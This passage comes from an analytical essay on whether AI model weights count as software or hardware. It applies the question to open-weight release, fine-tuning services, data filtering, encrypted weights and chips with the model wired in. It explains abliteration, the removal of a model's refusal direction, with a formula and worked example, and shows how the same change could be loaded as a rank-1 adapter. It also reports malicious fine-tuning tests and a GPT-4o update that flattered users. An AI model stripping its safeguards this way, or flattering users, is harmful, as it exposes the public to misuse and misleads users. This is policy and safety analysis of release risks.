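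Under Moor's definition, a tuned version on the provider's machines is software for both the customer and the provider, because both can retrain it. A copy on the customer's own machine is software for her but not for the developer.

Toh and Jain are probably too optimistic about detection. The complaints on OpenAI's forum suggest that automatic checks can reject harmless files, and the studies of weakened safeguards show that the checks can also miss real problems. A provider that discovers a problem months later can still switch off the tuned model and, if it has kept records, find out who used it, although this doesn't undo harm the model has already helped someone cause. If the provider discovers a gap in its tests, it can run better ones on every tuned model it stores.

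These powers help only if the provider uses them. If a company accepted every training file, tested nothing and kept no records, its customers could do much of what they could do with downloaded weights, and there would be a good case for regulating the service almost as strictly as a release. It would make more sense to base the rules on what a provider does to prevent misuse than on whether it offers fine-tuning.

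Toh and Jain also argue that testing an original model tells us little about the safety of versions that other people make from it. This applies to hosted models too, but a host can test each new version before anyone uses it. A developer that releases weights can't, so it has to test likely modifications in advance. Applying the same rules to both would be too strict on hosts, which don't need to predict every change their customers might make, but also too lenient, because hosts can reasonably be required to test every version they serve.

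## What open-weight release changes for developers, deployers and outsiders

A customer of a fine-tuning service can change a hosted model only in ways the provider allows, and only while the service is open. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with the right equipment and skill can change a copy without asking, and the developer can't change that copy.

### One model on several machines

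Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.ai, 2026), selected security partners tested the model first, other customers then got access through an API, and Z.ai published the weights last. The table applies Moor's definition to the model before and after that last step, assuming that weights are a program, that the API customer can't fine-tune the model, and that the downloader has the hardware and knowledge to train it.

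| Party | Z.ai's server, before release | Z.ai's server, after release | Downloader's machine, after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Software | Software | Hardware |
| API customer | Hardware | Hardware | Hardware |
| Downloader | Hardware | Hardware | Software |

After the release, Z.ai can still retrain the model on its own server, and its customers still can't. But anyone who downloads the weights can retrain their own copy, which Z.ai can't alter.

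We therefore have to classify each copy on a particular machine, as we did for the program with one copy on its author's laptop and another in a sealed device. If we classified GLM-5.3's weights in general, they would be both software and hardware for Z.ai. No one can change the weights as an abstract list of numbers either, because replacing one number gives a different list. If the downloader trains her copy on Welsh court judgments, her file changes and Z.ai's stays the same.

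Z.ai can publish a corrected version of GLM-5.3 under the same name and decide which file is the official one, but a downloader's copy changes only if she installs the new file. By contrast, a phone app that contains a small model may update itself. The copy on the phone is then software for the app's maker, who can rewrite it overnight, and hardware for the phone's owner. If the owner turns off automatic updates, it becomes hardware for both.

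### What the developer can no longer do

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI found a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, it could publish corrected weights and advise people to switch, but it couldn't make them switch.

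This matters more when many products use the same model. A flaw in the original weights can then cause failures in all of them at once. Each deployer has to install the correction separately, and some may never hear of it.

The developer also can't monitor use or close accounts as a host can. It can publish a filter for harmful requests along with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can leave the filter out.

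Licence terms do little to limit how people use open-weight models. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*).

### Deployers and their users

The hospital described earlier runs a symptom checker on its own copy of Mistral Large 4. If it can run the model, it can probably also train an adapter, since training one takes little more memory. If its engineers know how to do this, the weights are software for the hospital and hardware for Mistral. The symptom checker will work the same way next year unless the hospital changes it, but the hospital is also responsible for maintenance. If Mistral announces a serious fault in the model, someone at the hospital has to read the announcement, install the new weights and test the service again.

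For a hospital that builds the same service on GPT-6.2, the weights are hardware, but OpenAI can change them or stop offering them. This is less comfortable than owning ordinary hardware such as an X-ray machine, whose manufacturer doesn't usually change how it behaves from one day to the next. Michaelov and colleagues write that OpenAI has not always announced changes to ChatGPT, and that changes don't always reach all users at the same time. OpenAI may also retire the model, as it will retire GPT-4.1 in January 2027. But the hospital would benefit from a correction like the one to GPT-4o without doing anything.

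A third hospital might pay a cloud company to run Mistral Large 4. If the company doesn't offer fine-tuning, the weights are hardware for the hospital, as GPT-6.2's are. But if the company stops offering the model, the hospital can download the same weights and run them somewhere else. The open-weight release therefore makes it easier for the hospital to leave its supplier, even if it never changes the weights.

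For the patients, the weights are hardware in all three hospitals. A patient who is a programmer could download Mistral Large 4 and retrain it at home, but the hospital's symptom checker would still give her the same answers. She would have to persuade the hospital to change them. She may still benefit from the release, since a hospital with its own copy doesn't need to send her symptoms to an outside company.

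### What researchers gain from a fixed copy

A hosted model is adequate for some research. Michaelov and colleagues mention existence proofs, which show that a language model can do something at all. One success is enough, whichever version of the model produced it. Researchers can also use a hosted model to generate possible solutions to a problem, if they have an independent way to check them.

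Most research aims at conclusions that will still hold when someone else runs the model, which is hard if the provider might change or retire it. The two versions of GPT-3.5 that differed so much in recognising prime numbers are no longer available, so nobody can repeat that comparison. A downloaded model stays the same, but its public web page might change. Michaelov and colleagues therefore advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded a model, and to keep a copy to share if the licence permits. They should also describe their hardware, software and numerical precision, because the same weights can give different results on different systems.

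Weights also provide information that a chat window doesn't. Suppose a model suggests that a patient has pneumonia, and her doctor wants to know how confident it is. Someone with the weights can look up the probability the model gave this answer and the alternatives. A user of a chat service can only ask the model how sure it is, and the number in its reply may not match those probabilities.

Researchers need a network's weights to study the mechanisms inside it. They may also need the training data, for example to find out whether a model learned a certain habit from a certain kind of text.

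Much of this research depends on the weights staying the same, and would work just as well if they were like hardware that nobody could change. Other experiments require changing the weights. A researcher might disable part of a network to see which abilities it loses, or try to remove a model's safeguards to see how robust they are.

### Modified models in circulation

People have made many new models from released ones. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced fine-tuned models back to the models they came from. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent, which suggests that different people make similar changes. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads on the site went to models that people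 had derived from an original in two or more rounds.

A small share of these models are "uncensored", meaning that somebody has deliberately removed the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. One way to do this is to fine-tune the model on examples in which it complies. Another, called abliteration, makes use of a discovery from 2024 that a small part of a model's internal machinery can determine whether it refuses. Inside the network, each intermediate result is a list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow. Refusal corresponds roughly to one direction, and abliteration removes the part of each arrow that points that way. If the result is v and the direction is d, an arrow of length 1, the new result is

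v′ = v − (v · d)d

Take v = (2, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8). Then v · d = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so v′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along d. A person can build this subtraction into the weights permanently. The change to each matrix has rank 1, like the smallest low-rank adapter, but requires no further training.

Estimates of the number of uncensored models vary with the method of counting:

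- *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or about 1.7%. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.
- 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. An AI model sorted the candidates, so some are probably in the wrong category.
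- Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 in July 2026, going by the labels that their makers had attached.

Uncensored models are hard to remove because other accounts copy them. Specialised accounts reduce the models' numerical precision so that they fit on home computers, then publish the results under their own names. For example, huihui-ai published 192 uncensored models, from which other accounts made about 1,800 compressed versions. If Hugging Face deleted huihui-ai's account, those versions would remain, as would copies on other sites and private machines.

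Removal can still reduce access. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found. One of those accounts had published 936 copies, 11% of the total, and its models have since disappeared from Hugging Face. People who had already downloaded them still have them, but newcomers have to look elsewhere. In October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations, but Stokel-Walker found that the same person's other uncensored version of GLM-5.3 was still available in November.

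Removing a model's safeguards doesn't show that anyone intends to misuse it. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing them, told Stokel-Walker that it "turns a model into an answering machine". 10a Labs examined 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious because their purpose was hacking, fraud or something similar. The others could have legitimate or harmful uses. Even so, Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

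### The argument for judging a release by its modified versions

When a company decides whether to publish a model's weights, it can test how the model behaves as it is. There is an argument that such tests are not enough:

1. After release, anyone with enough equipment and skill can change the weights of a copy.
2. Nobody can recall the copies or make their holders install a correction.
3. We should judge an irreversible decision by everything it is likely to make possible.
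4. So we should judge a release by what modified versions are likely to do, as well as by how the original behaves.

The first premise applies Moor's second condition to everyone with the right means. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is a property of its weights, so it lasts only as long as the holder of a copy leaves it in place. But the argument doesn't require weights to be a program, so someone who regards them as data can accept all three premises.

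The second premise is true of copies people already have, though deleting a model from the main websites can slow its spread. The argument would be much weaker if developers could correct every copy remotely, because they could then respond to misuse when it happened, as the provider of a hosted model can.

The third premise includes the word "likely" because almost anything could contribute to a disaster. If a bare possibility of harm counted against a release, it would also count against publishing a chemistry textbook. The premise applies to good consequences too. People adapt open-weight models for languages and professions that large companies neglect, so a developer that considers only malicious modifications will underestimate the value of a release.

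The argument has influenced advice on testing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model include the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI carried out such an assessment before it released gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe trying to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker with expert staff, good data and millions of dollars' worth of computing. This attacker couldn't train an equally capable model from scratch, but could do a lot of further training on this one.

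The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities stayed about the same. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and gave it specialised data, including laboratory procedures in which it had to find mistakes inserted by another model.

This training made a large difference on some tests. One test asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The model that OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer, but the modified version scored above the 20% estimated for human experts. Testing only the original would have revealed very little about what an attacker could get from it. The modified version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained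 it for that task.

In cybersecurity, by contrast, training the model on 264 problems from hacking competitions hardly improved its scores on professional-level problems. In simulated computer networks, it and the other models the researchers tested failed every task unless they received hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. It failed mainly for more general reasons, such as managing its time badly or guessing instead of continuing to work.

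Under OpenAI's rules, a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers compared the modified model with OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had placed below this level. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the others. OpenAI reports in its model card for gpt-oss that its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model hadn't reached the High level in either field.

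These tests may not have found the worst case. Wallace and colleagues say their training data were limited and their tools fairly simple, and that an attacker might gain more by continuing the model's pre-training on documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR considered six urgent, and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of these and part of the sixth, which was to publish clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance but didn't disclose them, so outsiders can see the model's scores but can't tell how close they came to the thresholds.

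METR also points out a case that the review didn't cover. A biology start-up with more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined might retrain the model for its own research and publish the retrained model. An attacker without those resources could then start from the start-up's version.

### Limits of skill and computing

Most people can't retrain a large model, so for them its weights are hardware even after release. One might conclude that only a few experts matter and that a test like OpenAI's exaggerates the danger.

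Removing a model's safeguards is much easier than adding new abilities. OpenAI's researchers had some of the best tools in the world and still barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. By contrast, Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights, using low-rank adapters and less than $200 of computing. Until late 2025, people who removed safeguards generally needed to understand a network's internals, but Weidmann's tool, Heretic, reduced the work to one typed command. 10a Labs found that the number of new original uncensored models rose from about 89 a month before Heretic's release to about 338 a month afterwards.

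The largest models are still hard to run or modify on ordinary computers, so Concordia AI and Z.ai think the risk from modifying them comes mainly from well-resourced groups. However, one capable person can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, as people have already done with GLM-5.3. For a criminal who downloads such a version, the weights may be hardware, in the sense that he can't change them, but this protects no one because he doesn't need to. We therefore can't infer much about how many people can use a modified model from how many can make one, though running a very large model still takes expensive machines.

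### Added risk

A release may do little harm if equally capable tools are already available. On this view, the risk a modified model adds matters more than how dangerous it is on its own. Wallace and colleagues therefore compared gpt-oss with three other open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, at least one of the three already scored at or near the level of the original gpt-oss. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk but wouldn't greatly advance what open models could do. They hadn't tried to make the other models dangerous in the same way, so the true difference may have been even smaller.

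The comparison depends on what else is available, which can change quickly. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government prepare to monitor the risks and act on them. Open-weight models had become far better at hacking by the time Z.ai released GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports on tests by the security firm Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though still behind the leading models.

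We should compare an open-weight release with what a malicious person could already use, not with the best model in existence. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports an Anthropic test in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56. Judged on ability alone, GLM-5.3 seems to add nothing new, but most criminals couldn't use Mythos Preview because Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also reports that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which published both results, sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so independent tests of the safeguards would be valuable.

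Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied in October 2026 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. According to Blanco, Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of a publicly attributed attack is weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because planning an attack can take longer than a month and, since nobody can monitor private copies, victims may never learn which model an attacker used. Fasano and colleagues themselves note that people who defend computer systems can use the same abilities to find and repair weaknesses.

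Judging each release only by the risk it adds can also let small increases build up into a large one. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous knowledge, and a company releases one that scores 43. The company can fairly say that it has added little. If nine more companies each raise the best score by another three points, it will reach 70, even though each of them added as little as the first. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering the total risk as well as the increase.

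### Whether restriction misses the target

Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models may move risks elsewhere instead of reducing them. If people can't get such models openly and have no supervised alternative, some will use unofficial copies or switch to providers in countries with weaker rules, where their activity is harder to see. As evidence, Gomes cites the smuggling of restricted computer chips. By December 2025, US authorities had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips.

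He also argues that restriction harms some countries more than others. He cites research from 2024 which found that only 39 countries had public cloud data centres, and only 30 had ones offering the graphics processors used for AI. Few countries can train a leading model. A ministry in one of the others can adapt a smaller open-weight model to its own language and laws and run it on an ordinary server. Otherwise, it might have to send its citizens' data to a foreign company or not use a model at all.

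These are strong reasons to value open weights, but the evidence about smuggling is weaker than it seems. The controls may have had some effect even though some people got around them. Weights also differ from chips because anyone can copy them for almost nothing once they are public, so attempts to restrict them at that point will probably fail. A restriction has its best chance of working before release, when the developer has the only copies unless somebody has stolen them.

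Customers of fine-tuning services can also weaken safeguards, which is a good reason to supervise those services but not to ignore modified versions when deciding on a release. Considering modified versions doesn't mean opposing the release. Gomes himself supports safety tests before release and further tests after modification. A test may well show that even the worst modified version adds little danger, as OpenAI thought its testing of gpt-oss had shown.

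### Deciding how much to release

A developer has options between keeping the weights secret and giving them to everybody. Özcan and colleagues propose that a developer fully share its more capable models only when it has credible evidence that it can reduce the risks effectively. Until then, it could give less access. They note that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, because there is no common standard.

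Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, and Z.ai proposed a more detailed procedure in their framework of November 2026. It divides models into three zones:

| Zone | Level of risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for versions without safeguards | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further precautions | Release in stages, limit access to approved users, or offer an API while considering release |
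| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

To place a model in a zone, the developer considers where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it could do after modification, and how well society could cope with the harm. Because society's ability to cope can change, the right decision may change even if the model doesn't. For example, if all companies that sell synthetic DNA began checking orders for dangerous sequences, a model that can provide detailed information about viruses might become safer to publish.

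Concordia AI and Z.ai accept the main conclusion of the argument about modified versions. They say that developers must test models under malicious fine-tuning before an open-weight release. They also say that a model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability if its developer plans to publish the weights, because a host's precautions don't extend to downloaded copies. They recommend comparing each model with existing ones and taking the most care when releasing models that would exceed the best closed ones.

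The framework doesn't specify which test results would put a model in the yellow or red zone. It calls for a "holistic judgment", much as OpenAI does. This leaves much to the discretion of the developer, which usually wants to release its model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) identifies a similar gap in government policy. British and American public bodies have recognised that restricting release is one of the strongest safeguards, but there is no clear procedure for deciding when to use it.

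Concordia AI and Z.ai present the staged release of GLM-5.3 as good practice. It gave security partners a chance to find problems while Z.ai could still correct them. But Fasano and colleagues found the published model's safeguards easy to get around, so staging the release evidently didn't make them strong. Staged release helps only if the developer is willing to stop before the last stage.

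## Weights built to resist change

Anyone with the equipment and skill can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, as people have done with GLM-5.3. A developer might instead try to release weights that outsiders can run but can't change, so that the model stays hardware for them even on their own machines. The developer could try this by training the model to resist changes, locking the file, or building the weights into a chip.

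### Refusal and ignorance

Developers usually make a model safe after it has learned from a huge amount of text. If that text included papers on how viruses spread, the weights have absorbed some of that knowledge, and post-training teaches the model to decline questions about it without removing it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote earlier research that describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. They report that attackers could consistently undo existing protections within several hundred steps of further training, and often far fewer.

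Before training, the developer filters dangerous documents out of the data, so the model never learns from them. Someone who removes the model's refusals then uncovers very little dangerous knowledge. To get useful answers, they have to teach the model the subject, which requires suitable documents as well as a computer.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from the unfiltered collection. For the others, the researchers removed documents about biology that could also help someone make a weapon. They had a language model list telltale terms from 24,453 specialist documents, and flagged every document in the collection that contained at least two of them. More than 91% of the collection had too few of these terms to need further checks.

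The strong filter discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless, and so discarded only about 5%. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

The researchers used a public multiple-choice test on related but fairly harmless biology, with questions such as which viral vectors transfer genes efficiently. They didn't measure anyone's ability to build a weapon. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a harder version, the model rated each answer without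 seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance.

### How much retraining the filtered models withstood

The main attack trained each model on the specialist documents twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps, more than any earlier study the researchers compared with theirs. Two of the four attack runs adjusted all the weights, and the other two trained low-rank adapters. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, and O'Brien and colleagues reported a more than tenfold improvement over the best post-training methods.

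One of those methods was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal signals when it processes dangerous text. It did about as well as filtering as long as the weights weren't changed. But it quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models' scores on the biology test didn't change. A translation firm that fine-tunes its model every month is therefore much less likely to accidentally bring back the dangerous knowledge if it uses a filtered model rather than a circuit-broken one.

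Filtering seems to have done little harm to general performance, as the researchers found no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. But they warn that removing so much text might affect a model in ways that standard tests miss. Their filters also removed many harmless documents to catch the harmful ones.

However, a filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. The researchers acknowledge that a person who already has the right abstract can simply read it. This makes the weakness less of a concern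 for a single fact, but the model's help may still matter if the hard part is combining many papers that a novice wouldn't understand.

Besides withholding knowledge from the models, the researchers tried training them on false biology written by another model. This didn't help, and it often made the filtered models better at the test, perhaps because the false documents still taught them the vocabulary.

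Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for habits. In experiments, models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were no more consistently resistant to fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a scientific fact is precise and comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or comply with a harmful request. If they are right, filtering could keep a model from knowing how to culture a virus but couldn't keep it from becoming abusive.

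### Whether 10,000 steps is a lot

The attack used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the 550 billion used in the original training. It took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 to rent at $3 an hour each. The researchers concede that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands more.

They think data is the scarce ingredient. The public test and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous documents might be harder to assemble. So to change a model's weights, a person needs examples of what she wants the model to learn, as well as the file, the machine and the skill. A law firm already has examples of its house style on hand, but for a subject the developer has filtered out, examples may be the most expensive requirement.

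Filtering the training data also gives the developer an advantage over outsiders, even after release. The developer can keep the documents it removed and train the model on them at any time to restore the subject, whereas an outsider has to collect them first. The advantage is smaller if the documents came from public web pages, as most training text does, and it matters little while an equally capable unfiltered model is available for download.

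Later evidence on filtering training data is mixed. In a 2026 review, Casper and colleagues report several successes in removing knowledge of whole scientific fields. But they note that OpenAI's researchers found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, and that it has also failed for narrower scientific topics. They find it hard to say why, because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed. Larger models may also need more thorough filtering if they learn more from each document the filter misses. Hacking may be a poor candidate for filtering, because attacking a computer system requires much of the same knowledge as defending it.

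The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also small and fairly weak, and they lacked the training that turns a model into a chatbot. A cleverer attack might have extracted more from them. The study is good evidence that ignorance is more durable than refusal, but much weaker evidence about what would happen with a model the size of Mistral Large 4.

### Sealed copies

A developer can also encrypt the weights file without changing the model itself. The weights are then unreadable without a key, which the developer gives only to a program it trusts. A customer can store and copy the encrypted file, but editing it corrupts the weights.

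Apple has offered a version of this since 2020. An app maker can encrypt a model that ships inside an iPhone app, and Apple's servers store the key. When the app first loads the model, the phone fetches the key, and Apple's Core ML software decrypts the weights and runs them. The phone's owner can use the model but has no ordinary way to read or edit it. Like the game on the locked console, the weights are hardware for the owner and software for the app maker, who can update them. Apple also has some control because it runs the key servers and writes the operating system.

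The phone has to decrypt the weights to use them, so someone who breaks into the operating system may be able to copy them out of memory. Some server chips, including Nvidia's H100, guard against this kind of copying with a protected mode in which even the machine's owner can't read the data being processed. Before sending the decryption key, the developer's server checks a signed report showing which program the chip is running. If the owner has altered the program, the report doesn't match and the server doesn't send the key.

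Suppose a hospital received a closed model in this form. Information about its patients' symptoms would stay in the building, as it does with Mistral Large 4, but the hospital couldn't retrain the model. The developer could require a filter for harmful requests by withholding the key from any engine without one. If the developer found a fault, it could stop issuing keys for the old version, and the hospital would have to install the new one the next time it restarted the machine. A developer that releases open weights in the ordinary way can't enforce a filter or withdraw an old version. However, the hospital would depend on the developer almost as much as a hosted model's customer does, and researchers couldn't study the weights.

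The hospital could still write its own system message, or collect many answers and train another model on them, but neither would change the sealed weights.

But the seal has to hold on every customer's machine. If one customer out of a thousand extracts the weights and posts them, everybody has an ordinary open-weight model. The developer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, because the manufacturer's signature is the developer's only evidence of what is happening on a machine it can't see.

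### A model wired into a chip

Taalas, a company in Toronto, has gone further and made the weights part of the circuit. In February 2026 it announced the HC1, a chip with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B built in. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic, the company's chief executive, writes that the chip produced 17,000 tokens per second for each user in Taalas's own test, nearly ten times as many as the fastest alternative. At roughly three quarters of a word per token, this is more than 12,000 words a second. Taalas's product page describes the HC1 as a technology demonstrator with an area of 815 square millimetres and 53 billion transistors.

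An ordinary chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. On the HC1, a single transistor both stores a weight and multiplies by it, according to The Next Platform, which interviewed the company for *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026). To save space, Taalas stored each weight in three or six bits, which Bajic admits makes the answers somewhat worse. The next generation of chips should hold 20 billion weights each, so a model with a trillion weights, like Mistral Large 4, would need about 50 chips.

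To build in a different model, Taalas changes two of the chip's metal layers, and says it can go from a new set of weights to a working card in two months. This doesn't alter existing chips, so a customer who wants the new model has to buy new cards, as she would to get a faster processor.

Larger companies are taking the idea seriously. AMD agreed in August to buy Taalas and plans to combine its technology with AMD's own graphics processors (AMD, 2026). The purchase closed on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, nearly half of which is conditional (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*).

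The wired weights are hardware for everyone, including the customer, Meta, which trained the model, and Taalas, which can't rewrite a finished chip. As with GLM-5.3, the answer differs from copy to copy, because the file that Taalas worked from is still software for Meta and the many people who have downloaded it, all of whom can edit it.

It is less clear that the chip's weights are a program. One argument for calling weights instructions was that an inference engine works through them step by step. On the HC1, nothing reads a weight and then acts on it, because the transistor that stores the weight also does the arithmetic. The chip is like Samuel's dishwasher, whose wiring fixes the cycle. The UK Supreme Court would apparently still call the weights a program, but they are hardware in Moor's sense either way.

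### The adapter memory

The HC1 contains ordinary rewritable memory alongside its wired weights, and Bajic says the chip supports fine-tuning through low-rank adapters. The circuit computes xW from the wired weights, and the adapter adds xAB.

The provider of a hosted model can merge an adapter, AB, into the original weights, W, but nobody can do this on the HC1, because W is in the chip's metal. In this case it is natural to call the chip a computer and the adapter a program for it, and to count only the adapter as software.

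A small program can make a large difference, though. Abliteration, which removes a model's refusals, subtracts from each intermediate result v the part that points in a certain direction d. If v = xW, then

v′ = xW − (xWdᵀ)d = x(W + AB), where A = −Wdᵀ and B = d

This is an adapter of rank 1. If the chip accepts adapters in the right places, someone who can load one could remove the model's refusals without changing the wired weights. He could work out A from the public Llama file, although the result would be slightly inexact because the chip's weights are rounded. If a company had wired in a model whose weights were secret, he would have to calculate or train the adapter another way.

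Whether a wired model keeps its safeguards therefore depends on who controls the adapter memory. At launch, Taalas kept the chips and let people use them through a chatbot and an API, so it could decide which adapters to load. Someone who buys a device containing the chip could try to break into the memory. *AI baked into silicon*, a blog post about the HC1, predicts that this would be harder than fine-tuning an open-weight model but possible for people with resources, and that any working method will spread.

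A manufacturer could close the memory to everyone, but it would then lose its only means of repair. If a talking blood pressure monitor told some patients to stop taking their medicine, the manufacturer might be able to correct the advice overnight if the chip accepted adapters. Otherwise it would have to recall the monitors or replace the chips, at least two months later. According to the same blog post, companies need to test a model thoroughly before they put it into millions of chips.

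### Mortal computation

Weights in metal are less tied to a particular machine than the learned values in what the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called "mortal" computation in 2022. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes his description of ordinary computing, in which the same program or set of weights can run on another physical copy of the hardware. The knowledge in the weights is then "immortal", because it outlasts any particular machine. In mortal computation, the learned values are useful only on the device that learned them, so the computation "dies with the hardware".

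Engineers could build a network from cheap analogue parts that all differ slightly, with each device learning to work with its own irregularities. One device might compensate for a sluggish connection by strengthening it. Its settings won't work on a second device whose connections are sluggish in other places. *Mortal Computation* (2023) describes this as software that cannot be separated from its hardware. When the device fails, both its irregularities and what it learned are lost.

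The HC1's computation, by contrast, is immortal, even though nobody can change the chip's wired weights. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* counts a computation as immortal if it consists of standard operations that any suitable machine can carry out, and as mortal otherwise. The HC1's circuits are fully digital, so its multiplications and additions give the same results on any machine that follows the same rules. If someone destroyed every HC1, Llama 3.1 8B would still exist in files all over the world, and Taalas could presumably make the chip again.

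By contrast, the owner of the analogue device can keep training it, so its settings may be software for her, if they are a program at all. But she can't give anyone a working copy. Moor's distinction depends on whether a person can change a program, while Hinton's depends on whether the program can move to another machine, so answering one question doesn't answer the other.

Hinton's distinction matters more for release. Publishing mortal weights would be useless, since each device would have to learn for itself. Nobody could make a thousand copies of a version that lacked safeguards. But a company that found a fault couldn't correct one device and send the correction to the rest.

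### Hardware or costlier software

It seems better to call a filtered model's weights software that is hard to change in one respect than to call them hardware. A hobbyist can overwrite any number in the file, teach the model Welsh law, or merge it with another model. She can't teach it the missing biology without the right documents, so for her the model is hardware with respect to that subject, just as a model is hardware for a law firm that can't afford to remove a newspaper's influence from it. But a laboratory with the documents could probably teach it the biology.

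The HC1 is nearly the reverse, because its weights are fixed but an adapter can still change how the model behaves. Chip engineers can even alter the metal wiring on a prototype, using an ion beam to cut and rejoin connections. The difference between a filtered file and a wired chip must therefore be how much a change costs and how often someone has to pay for it.

Suppose it costs $200,000 to teach a filtered model the missing subject, and 10,000 people want the result. One group can pay for the training and publish the new file, which comes to $20 a person, and nobody else needs any documents or skill. If rewiring a chip costs $1,000, changing 10,000 chips costs $10 million, because a changed chip can't be downloaded. A sealed file is like the filtered one, since a single successful theft can supply everybody.

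A developer that relies on filtering should consider what the best-equipped person likely to try to get around it could do, rather than the average downloader. For a wired chip, the average owner matters more, at least until someone finds a cheap way into the adapter memory.

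## How the law treats transferring, hosting and modifying weights

By Moor's definition, a model's weights are software for a person who can change them. The laws that matter most for weights use other tests. American export officials ask whether a controlled item has reached a foreigner. European regulators ask how a developer licensed a model and how much computing power someone used to modify it. A court hearing an injury claim will ask who made the product and who could still have corrected it. These tests sometimes give the same result as Moor's, but usually for different reasons.

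### Software, technology and published material

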